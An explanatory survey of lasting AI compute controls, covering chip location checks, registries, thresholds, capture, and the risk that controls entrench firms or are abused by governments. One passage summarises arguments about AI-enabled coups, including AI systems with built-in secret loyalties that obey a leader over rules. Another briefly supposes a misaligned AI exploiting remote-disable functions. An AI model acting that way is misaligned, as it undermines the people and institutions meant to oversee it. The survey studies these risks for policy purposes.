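# Risks that lasting AI controls entrench dominant firms and states or enable abuse

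## What lasting AI controls are and what their critics fear

Lasting AI controls are technical or legal means of overseeing artificial intelligence that are designed to outlast the rule or government that introduced them. Examples include a chip function that reports the chip's location and an official list of who owns such chips. Most proposals concern the specialised chips used to train large AI systems, because a few companies in a few countries still supply nearly all of them. Supporters want governments to use this concentration of supply before it erodes. Critics reply that a control built to last will also be hard to remove if it turns out badly or if someone with other aims takes charge of it.

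### Compute and the firms that supply it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on a very large body of data. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

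AI developers need data and algorithms as well as chips, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to govern, because data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy and nobody can take them back after publication. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and their holders can unplug them. While one user is running work on a chip, others can't use it. Thousands of chips together need a large building with heavy cooling and its own power allocation, which is difficult (though not impossible) to hide.

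The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Sastry and colleagues collected market data from 2020 to 2023, in which Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) and TSMC did about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at the most advanced process generations. Those figures are now old, but Barnett still describes a small number of plants as making virtually all high-end AI chips. Newcomers would find it hard to compete, since ASML's machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022 were AI chips, so a rule about them could in principle leave phones and laptops alone.

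Two trends work against this arrangement. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports assessments of its progress that range from "generations behind" to near parity with recent Western designs. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates of that gain from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years at the threefold rate, or in less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

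How much this undermines control over chips depends on which danger one fears. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, more people can reach that level with untracked chips every year, and Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. Control over chips is more promising if the worry is whatever the strongest systems can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that the leading developers keep using more compute, so they should remain few and visible as long as more compute keeps producing better systems.

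### Three families of control

On-chip mechanisms are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report on the chip or limit what it can do. In location verification, the simplest example, a server at a known place times the chip's reply to a message, and a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Nvidia already runs a tool with a similar purpose, Fleet Intelligence, which it says covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

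Registries and reporting rules give officials information about who holds or rents AI chips. Sastry and colleagues sketch a chip registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would have to record each transfer of an AI chip, so that auditors could work out who diverted a missing one. For rented chips, a know-your-customer rule requires a cloud company to identify its large customers and report some of them.

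Some legal rules impose duties only above a set amount of training compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

These controls vary in how long they last. A legislature can repeal a threshold in one vote. Copies of a registry can survive the repeal of the law behind it, and a circuit in a chip already sold stays there until the owner scraps the chip. In January 2025, a new US administration revoked an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report large computing clusters, which gave advocates of durable controls a reason to care about these differences.

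### The case for acting now

Hardware controls would take years to put in place. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms fully, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips made without the mechanism would keep working without it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects a significant share of the world's compute to sit outside any hardware control for years, but he doesn't regard this as fatal. The governments behind the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, also accepted a long transition while holding new production to a stricter standard.

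Barnett makes the fullest case for urgency. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of the most advanced AI, and he writes as an advocate. He ranks the ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Because nobody knows how much chip proliferation would be too much, he concludes that governments that wait for a clear signal will act too late.

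O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, start from the same lead times but ask for less. They argue that technical research can't be purely reactive, so researchers should build tools now that governments may later choose to use or leave alone. Barnett, by contrast, wants location tracking that is always on, so that a chip must prove where it is to function at all. Lead times are a good reason to start research early but a weaker reason to switch a control on early, and they hardly matter for registries and thresholds, which need no new hardware. Ansari even rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, partly because Nvidia's H100 chip already has security hardware that could support them. Barnett also assesses what governments lose by delay but assumes that the downsides of acting today are relatively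 small, which critics dispute.

### Four objections

One fear is that on-chip mechanisms would amount to backdoors or kill switches, whatever their designers call them. A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal security and that the owner does not control. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working. The obvious candidate is the chip licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. Anyone who holds or steals the signing key could halt another country's data centres. Sastry and colleagues, who see much promise in governing compute, concede that attackers or even a misaligned AI system might exploit a remote-disable function, causing large financial losses and in some cases danger to life. Defenders can answer that a location check disables nothing, which is true of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on locating chips.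 Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in December 2026 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. But people who suspect that a kill switch will follow can point to a stricter proposal that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans for next year. It would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

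A second complaint is about surveillance and commercial advantage. A useful registry would record who has how many chips, where, and perhaps for what, which spies and competitors would like to know. Sastry and colleagues call such a collection a uniquely attractive target for espionage, and add that an employee who moves from the regulator to a rival firm could carry an advantage along. Critics also fear function creep, the use of data or powers for purposes other than those for which lawmakers created them. Fleet Intelligence is a mild and quite open example of such a shift. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to help customers monitor the performance of their chips, as Infobae notes, and within a year it was being used for export audits. The usual reply is to keep the scope narrow. A know-your-customer duty that starts at the compute for a 10^26-operation model would have applied only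 to buyers spending $100 million or more at 2024 prices, which excludes private individuals and university laboratories. But compute gets cheaper, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a threshold that is high today will eventually cover a sizeable part of the industry.

Others object that the rules are premature. Ansari cites Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so thresholds fixed in law will probably fail. The EU's threshold stays the same until officials amend it, while the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold rise in two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, some of them harmless, while missing small ones that matter. For example, a developer can train a large model, never release it, and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs.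 Hardware worsens lock-in, where a design persists because changing it has become too difficult or expensive. If someone breaks a cryptographic method built into a chip, the chip has to be replaced. Some engineers therefore propose chips with programmable rules that the authorities can update. This helps with obsolescence, but the proposals tend to understate the risk that a later government could easily turn an updatable rule to another use.

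Another objection concerns legitimacy, or who gets to set the controls. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres open to paying customers) and that 30 of those offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU-equipped regions, against 52 in the rest of the world. A control that Washington places in American-designed chips would bind many people who have no vote in the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, supporters' favourite comparison, is an awkward precedent because it works with the consent of member states and, as Ansari observes, cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely. Governments that see a control as an instrument of American dominance also have a reason to buy or build chips elsewhere,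 which reduces the concentration of supply that made the control possible. Gomes proposes that regional bodies, for instance under the African Union or Mercosur, carry out the checks.

### Entrenchment and abuse

These objections conflate two harms with different causes. Entrenchment occurs when a control gives an already leading firm or state a lasting advantage without anyone breaking a rule. Abuse occurs when someone with power over a control uses it for a purpose other than the one that justified it.

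Barnett's recommendations show how controls could entrench dominant firms even if every official involved acted honestly. He calls the concentration of the chip supply chain an asset that governments should preserve, and suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips so that they rent from large cloud companies instead. He argues that this is safer because a few big data centres are easier to track than thousands of small ones. But Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would face fewer rivals, and the largest cloud companies would gain customers who had no other way to get the chips.

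Abuse requires someone to misuse a control. An official might search a customer registry for the accounts of political opponents, or a government might hold back chip licences to win a tariff dispute. The standard protections are courts, audits and multi-party authorisation, which requires several independent bodies to approve any use of a control. These protections do little about entrenchment, which involves no misuse to catch, and they may add to it. Sastry and colleagues warn that multi-party control could concentrate enormous power in each party with a veto. Remedies for entrenchment include exemptions for small users, regular reviews, and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Chip licences have the opposite default, because the chip stops working when its licence expires.

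Regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve themselves, falls between entrenchment and abuse, because lobbying is usually legal but its results can be far from neutral.

### Why so much of the evidence is borrowed

Almost no lasting AI controls have operated long enough for anyone to see whether they entrench incumbents or invite abuse. Ansari examines twenty proposed mechanisms and rates on-chip metering of compute and hardware off-switches as still needing research. No prototype exists for a scheme in which several parties must approve a training run. The most direct evidence is the record of existing AI chip export controls and the first AI laws, but the main chip controls date only from October 2022.

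Supporters and critics of lasting AI controls both draw on examples from other fields. Supporters cite nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons inspections and the identity checks that banks perform. Critics cite earlier attempts to build government access into communications technology, and registers that officials later used for other purposes. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with enriched uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades, but admit that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike chips, uranium gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up.

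Theory can show how a control might favour incumbents, but not how often it does. Engineering analysis can establish what a design would withstand, but not who will hold the keys. Historical cases show that a kind of abuse has happened, but they are a skewed sample because scandals are much better documented than registries that nobody misused. Statistical studies of regulation in other industries can measure effects on large and small firms, though the results carry over to AI only if AI firms respond in a similar way. Surveys record only what people say they would accept, and a court ruling settles only one dispute under one country's law.

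## Theoretical arguments about capture, power and timing

The best-known argument that lasting AI controls would serve the firms they bind comes from economic research on trucking, oil refining and airlines. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now known as regulatory capture. Economists had commonly assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

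### Why firms might want regulation

Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Only the state can lawfully force people to pay or obey, and an industry can profit from that power through subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. In return, the industry offers politicians money and votes. Each voter loses only a little from any one rule and so has little reason to study or oppose it, whereas the firms have a great deal at stake.

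Firms tend to prefer limits on competitors over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. Half as much in cash would have pleased the industry equally, but existing refiners would have had to share it with anyone who built a new refinery. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

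Some AI proposals would create this kind of control over entry. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on aircraft certification, in which a firm would need a regulator's authorisation before training any model above a large compute threshold. The aim is safety, but if Stigler was right, established AI firms would favour the scheme anyway. The chief executives of some AI firms have publicly supported approval rules, which fits capture and sincere belief in their own warnings equally well.

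Later work modelled how firms influence regulators. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models in which legislators rely on an agency that knows more than they do about the regulated firm, so the firm gains if the agency keeps quiet. Firms can win the agency over with selective information, threats, pressure on committee members, or jobs after government service (the "revolving door"). De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a job can work better than a bribe because it is public, so serving regulators learn that the firm rewards leniency. Capture therefore needn't involve corruption, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes in applying the theory to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names fast innovation, firms that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture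 more likely, and AI meets all of them. On-chip mechanisms would probably widen the knowledge gap, because the chip's designer would understand the mechanism better than any inspector.

The evidence for capture is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Stigler's main test concerned the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States with shorter rail hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, had stricter limits, and he took this as evidence of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation: states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking only a few years after Stigler wrote, which fits poorly with a theory that emphasised barriers to entry.

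Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a similar reversal. Historians had long blamed incumbent broadcasters for a 1927 decision not to widen the US radio band. A closer study found no sign that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that these scholars demand proof that regulators abandoned the public interest at industry's request. Perhaps no case can meet that standard without controversy. If almost nothing could count as proof, a shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that capture is rare.

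Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, in which a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip registry has benefits of 100 and costs of 40. If industry influence destroys 30 of the benefits, the registry still has a net benefit of 30 and is worth keeping. If influence destroys 70, the registry does a net harm of 10 and legislators should abolish it. Repeal would not remove an on-chip mechanism from chips already sold, even if industry influence grew later.

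Capture can also be a reason to favour lasting controls. Moss and Carpenter think firms now press more often to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture, than to extend it. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, likewise find the evidence on banks consistent with capture that reduces support for tighter rules. If AI companies behave like banks, lasting controls would be harder for their lobbyists to undo. The record of the first AI laws can help test that comparison by showing whether the largest developers lobbied for stricter or looser rules.

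The type of regulator also matters. Moss and Carpenter attribute the decline of the older, entry-blocking kind of capture partly to single-industry agencies becoming less common. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1969 that commissions closely involved in one industry's affairs are exposed to strong pressure from interest groups (reproduced in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). An agency that oversaw only AI chips would be more like the Civil Aeronautics Board than like an environmental regulator that deals with every industry.

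### The fixed-cost argument

Rules can favour large firms even if nobody lobbies for them, because a security audit or a reporting system often costs about the same whatever the firm's size. Again with invented figures, a duty that costs $2 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million and 0.02 percent for a firm that earns $10 billion. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that the economist Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's theory into a formal model, made the same point about drug approval and post-2008 bank rules. He applied it even to regulations that may do good on balance.

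The larger firm may even come out ahead. If the duty keeps out a rival that would have taken 0.1 percent of its sales, or $10 million a year, then at a 30 percent profit margin the firm avoids losing $3 million. Complying costs it $2 million, so it gains $1 million a year, even though it could truthfully call the rule a burden.

The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. If the duty covers only firms with revenue above $500 million, the heaviest burden falls to 0.4 percent of revenue. That burden equals the cost of the duty divided by the revenue threshold, so a duty costing $50 million would still take 10 percent of revenue from a firm just over the threshold. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes further and would scale duties to a developer's capabilities and footprint, with the heaviest on the largest laboratories. An exemption for small firms is poor evidence that industry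 did not influence a rule, because such concessions are politically normal. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, against 3.8 percent for the largest.

The type of exemption also matters. Thresholds based on a model's characteristics tend to reach smaller firms over time, so *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating the developer as a company instead of each model. A revenue threshold suits that approach, since a firm doesn't cross it merely because compute has become cheaper.

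Designing and testing an on-chip mechanism is a fixed cost for the chip designer, so exemptions for AI developers do not reduce it. If that cost is $50 million (also an invented figure), it adds $25 to each chip for a company that sells two million and $2,500 for a newcomer that sells 20,000. If the law requires the mechanism in every advanced chip, Nvidia could absorb the cost far more easily than a start-up.

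This argument assumes that compliance costs are mostly fixed and are large enough to change what firms do. Statistical studies of other regulated industries bear on both assumptions. The second may not hold for the very largest models, because a firm prepared to spend $100 million on a training run will not abandon it over a rule that costs $2 million to follow. The argument is stronger for small cloud companies, universities, and firms that adapt other people's models.

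### Concentrated power

Critics who worry about power object to central control itself, regardless of who profits from it. Sastry and colleagues support governing compute but also describe this danger. They think control over computing is now fairly widely distributed, although control over the supply chain for AI chips is not. A regulator that could allocate large amounts of compute, or shut it off, would centralise control over a resource that economies and governments increasingly need. They cite historical work linking centralised power to entrenched inequality, suppression of dissent and bad economic decisions. They also admit that their more dramatic ideas, such as a joint international AI project, would concentrate development further.

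Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of model development would give some people full access to the most powerful models and leave everyone else with restricted versions. He thought this concentration of power would be unstable and unjust, and wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued the same year in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that enforcing a worldwide limit on AI development would require sweeping surveillance and coercion, which he regarded as a serious danger in itself.

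In reply, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and limit compute controls to harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, leaving the rest to fines and lawsuits. For the remaining controls, they want safeguards such as whistleblower protection and internal inspectors. They hope that new technology will let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. If this works and the limits hold, Howard's objection is much weaker against their proposal, though it still applies to broader licensing schemes. The most relevant evidence on whether such limits usually hold is how registers that governments built for narrow purposes were later used.

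The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting capable AI to a few organisations also makes society less resilient, meaning less able to absorb harm and recover. The defenders of hospitals and power grids have fewer tools, and a failure at one of those organisations affects everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and expect most of its risks to arise where people deploy it, so they want governments to build resilience. People who fear a single catastrophe will answer that resilience doesn't help if society cannot recover from the harm. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI could cause such harm before defences adapt, which evidence about registries or chip controls cannot settle.

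### Coups with fewer accomplices

Coup leaders have always needed accomplices, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do this work and so remove the check that needing accomplices places on would-be coup leaders. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to an institution's head rather than its rules, secret loyalties that a developer might build into a system, and small groups with exclusive access to capabilities useful for seizing power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises a similar concern about government agencies. Unless the law requires otherwise, officials could deploy systems that obey every order without fear of prosecution or moral qualms, and one system might eventually do the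 work of a whole bureaucracy.

Supporters of AI controls can use this argument, because a laboratory's leaders are among the people who might stage such a coup. Audits could check the laboratory's models for hidden loyalties, and reports on computing clusters might reveal that one company had pulled far ahead of the rest. But controls could also help a head of government stage a coup. A president who could refuse chip licences to every laboratory but one would create the exclusive access feared in this argument.

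The argument is therefore much stronger against controls that can stop chips from working than against controls that only report on them. Engineering studies can show whether multi-party authorisation would prevent one person from controlling a licence system, but not whether AI could replace enough soldiers and officials to make a coup easy. Past coups offer little evidence on that second question because they all depended on people.

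### When the regulator is the threat

Fear of capture concerns regulators too weak to resist industry, but in 2026 a number of writers began to worry about a strong and hostile regulator. They did so because of the US government's treatment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who had spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, opposed the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk and defended himself against the charge of hypocrisy. In June, sources told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models after Amazon reported a way around one model's safeguards. The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the models offline. Policy researchers and industry critics complained that Washington was regulating through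 emergency intervention, without a clear process.

Legislators design a control with a lawful and reasonably competent regulator in mind, but it passes to whoever governs next. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that a successor government can exploit the systems an earlier one built to make AI governable. This risk grows the longer a control lasts. If the chance that a government willing to abuse a control takes office is 3 percent in any year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such government is about 14 percent over five years and 37 percent over fifteen. A sunset clause helps only if the control lapses before such a government takes office, since a government that wanted to abuse the control could also try to renew it.

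One reply is that US officials needed no lasting AI control to act against Anthropic, because they used procurement and export powers they already had. Rejecting chip registries and licences would leave such powers in place, so critics of a particular control have to show how much it would add to them. A statute that set out who decides, what evidence they need and how their decisions can be appealed might restrict officials more than the current ad hoc approach does. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* takes roughly this view. It objects that nobody knows who has the final say over AI rules, but accepts that the recent turn to regulation reflects serious security concerns.

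Others think that critics of the state overlook the power of the companies. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* responds to Ball's view that the coercion of Anthropic eroded democracy by arguing that a nation-state must keep a monopoly on the use of force. Just Security adds that a government that refuses to regulate the leading laboratories remains at their mercy, because it still needs them. These are good reasons for a government to have some authority over AI companies. They are much weaker grounds for deciding whether to build that authority into chips or write it into law, where courts can review it and voters can change it.

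Weak safeguards may also be a more likely problem than abuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines a state that is at once the economy's largest producer of data, a major user of it and the regulator of everyone else's use. It predicts under-protection more than abuse, because such a regulator has to limit its own use of data. By analogy, a government that finds a chip registry useful for tax or immigration work might never misuse it dramatically but also never limit access to it. The absence of known abuse would then be only modest reassurance. Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot resolve these tensions, because the hardware controls that are strongest at verification and enforcement also provoke the strongest political objections.

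### Collingridge's dilemma and the option to wait

The risk that a control will be captured or abused is a reason to wait until the need for it is clear, but waiting makes the technology harder to change. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that a society can change a technology easily early in its life but cannot yet foresee its harms. For example, a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Once the harms are obvious, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

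Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, leave other options open, and do limited damage if they prove mistaken. Advocates of early AI controls can cite the first half of his dilemma, and Barnett's case for urgency is a version of it. But an on-chip mechanism is also a new technology. Nobody can fully foresee how it might be misused or easily remove it, so by Collingridge's advice, early action has to be reversible.

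Whether to install a control now or wait depends partly on the chance that it can still be installed later. Suppose a control costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if a danger is real, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is. Installing the control now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Waiting to learn whether the danger is real avoids the cost if it is not, but by then it may be too late to install the control. If *q* is the chance that installation is still possible, waiting is worth 0.3 × (100 − 10) × *q* = 27*q*, which exceeds 20 only if *q* is above 0.74.

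Now suppose that any installed control also adds an expected harm of 8 from abuse. Installing now is worth 12. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 82 × *q*, or 24.6*q*, because governments that wait avoid both the control and the risk of its abuse in the 70 percent of cases where the danger is not real. The value of *q* above which waiting is better falls to 0.49. The table shows results under other invented assumptions.

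| Assumptions (30% chance that the danger is real, control costs 10) | Install now | Wait | Waiting wins if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 100, no abuse | 20 | 27*q* | 0.74 |
| Loss of 100, abuse costs 8 | 12 | 24.6*q* | 0.49 |
| Loss of 100, abuse costs 8 if the danger is real and 2 if it is not | 16.2 | 24.6*q* | 0.66 |
| Loss of 1,000, abuse costs 8 | 282 | 294.6*q* | 0.96 |
| Loss of 1,000, abuse costs 250 | 40 | 222*q* | 0.18 |

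In the third row, legislators remove the control once they learn that the danger is not real. This reduces the harm from abuse, so early installation looks better than in the second row. Advocates who want governments to act soon therefore have a reason to prefer controls that governments can withdraw, since any feature that makes a control permanent weakens the case for installing it early. Regular reviews are an easy way to get some of this benefit. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to revisit thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. Mehta proposes annual reviews, plus a faster route for emergencies, because he expects a fixed reporting format to become rigid.

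The last two rows show why people with similar facts can disagree sharply. Anyone who expects an enormous loss without the control will want it now, unless it will almost certainly still be available later. Someone who thinks abuse of the control could also be enormous, for example by helping someone seize a state, will prefer to wait even if a later chance is unlikely. A calculation that includes only one of these catastrophes will reliably favour the policy that avoids it.

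The example also overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that governments learn the truth in time. If there is a 90 percent chance that the control can still be installed and an 80 percent chance that the warning comes early enough, the effective value of *q* is 0.72, just below the 0.74 needed to justify waiting in the first row. Barnett's claim that there will be no clear signal implies that the chance of an early enough warning is low.

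Preparing while waiting can be better than either installing controls now or waiting without preparation. With *q* at 0.5 and no abuse cost, waiting is worth 13.5. If research costing 2 raised *q* to 0.9, waiting would be worth 24.3 − 2 = 22.3, more than installing now. This supports O'Gara and colleagues, who want researchers to build tools that governments may never use. It does not necessarily support shipping chips with a dormant control, because attackers might exploit the control or a government might switch it on.

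Real-world evidence can help estimate several of the numbers. The growth of chip supply outside American control is evidence about *q*, and we should be able to see from the record of chip export controls how fast that supply is growing. Earlier cases of built-in government access, and of registers later used for a different purpose, can help estimate the harm from abuse. The chance that the danger is real has to be estimated from research on AI itself, not from evidence about regulation.

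### Private governance and regulatory markets

Some proposals try to reduce both capture and central power by not leaving supervision to a single agency. Ball would let government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that opted in and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. The scheme would also have to compete with ordinary liability law, because developers that found it useless could stay out.

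In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed regulatory markets, in which developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Government would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve and audit whether they do. Mehta thinks such a market could coexist with a public coordinator that collected reports from all the private regulators and looked for risks building up across the industry. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is relevant to Stigler's argument that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit.

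Both schemes have capture risks of their own, and the most serious is that the regulated firm chooses its regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The danger may be greater in AI because there are so few leading developers. A certifier with four large clients would lose perhaps a quarter of its income if its strictness drove one away. Ball says that his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation. But officials would need enough expertise to recognise laxity, and a shortage of expertise in government is one of the main reasons for using private bodies.

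The liability protection could also entrench large firms. Certification is another partly fixed cost, so a small developer might be unable to afford it and would remain exposed to lawsuits that its larger rivals were protected from. Ball's remedy is competition between certifiers, which might give small firms cheaper options. But if government authorised only two or three certifiers, they would enjoy the protection from new competitors that Stigler described.

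Private governance protects only partly against a hostile government. Several certifiers are harder to commandeer than one agency, and courts would have contracts to enforce. But the government that authorises the certifiers could threaten to drop any that approved a developer it disliked. Ball's scheme is easier to undo than an on-chip mechanism, because firms can leave it and legislators can repeal it. However, because joining is voluntary, the scheme cannot restrain a developer that refuses. It also does not cover chips, so a government that wanted to locate advanced chips or disable some of them would still need a registry or an on-chip mechanism.

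## What engineering studies show on-chip controls could do

A government that wants to locate or disable advanced chips needs some function inside the chip, and engineers have described several such functions in enough detail to compare. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest early account. O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Nearly all of this work is design analysis, and few of the mechanisms exist even as prototypes.

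All the designs rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. For a location check or a usage report, the chip holds the private key and signs statements about itself. For a chip licence, a regulator or manufacturer holds the private key and signs permissions that the chip checks.

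### Location verification

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs and returns it, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds they can cover at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

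Real replies are slower than this limit, because internet cables rarely run straight and networks get busy. Suppose a chip is 600 kilometres from the server, the cables between them run for 900 kilometres, and the equipment along the way adds a millisecond. The reply takes 10 milliseconds, so the server can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements can't rule that out. That would discourage owners from slowing their replies, but honest owners with poor connections would be suspected too.

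Locating a chip only to within a large circle can still settle some export questions. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. It is much harder to verify that a chip is in a data centre 100 kilometres from a restricted border, because a nearby server would need a reply in under a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues think satellite links might provide the extra accuracy there, though they would require antennas and access fees.

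Location checks are also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a software-based system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic location verification among the mechanisms the Chip Security Act could require before export, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already verifies chip locations for audits.

The location check shows roughly where a chip is but not what work it is doing. The main technical difficulty is that chips kept off the internet for security cannot reply. Many leading developers are moving towards isolating their chips in this way to protect their models from theft, so a strict duty to answer location checks would push them to weaken their security or ask for an exemption.

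A plain location check cannot stop a chip from working, but designers can add a region lock, which disables the chip if it fails the check. Barnett proposes such a lock, under which a chip must prove where it is to function at all. The timing and signatures work the same way with or without the lock, but the lock completely changes the political character of the mechanism.

### Metering and attested reports

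Metering counts how much work a chip has done, for example in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy. The chip signs the total and sends it to a regulator or auditor. Ideally it does this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip whose contents other software cannot read or change. The same signature can cover the software the chip is running, which is called attestation. Cloud companies already use attestation to check that nobody has altered their machines.

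A regulator can learn little from one chip's operation count about whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would complete about 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 11,600 such chips for 100 days. The regulator would have to add up reports from thousands of chips and know which had worked together.

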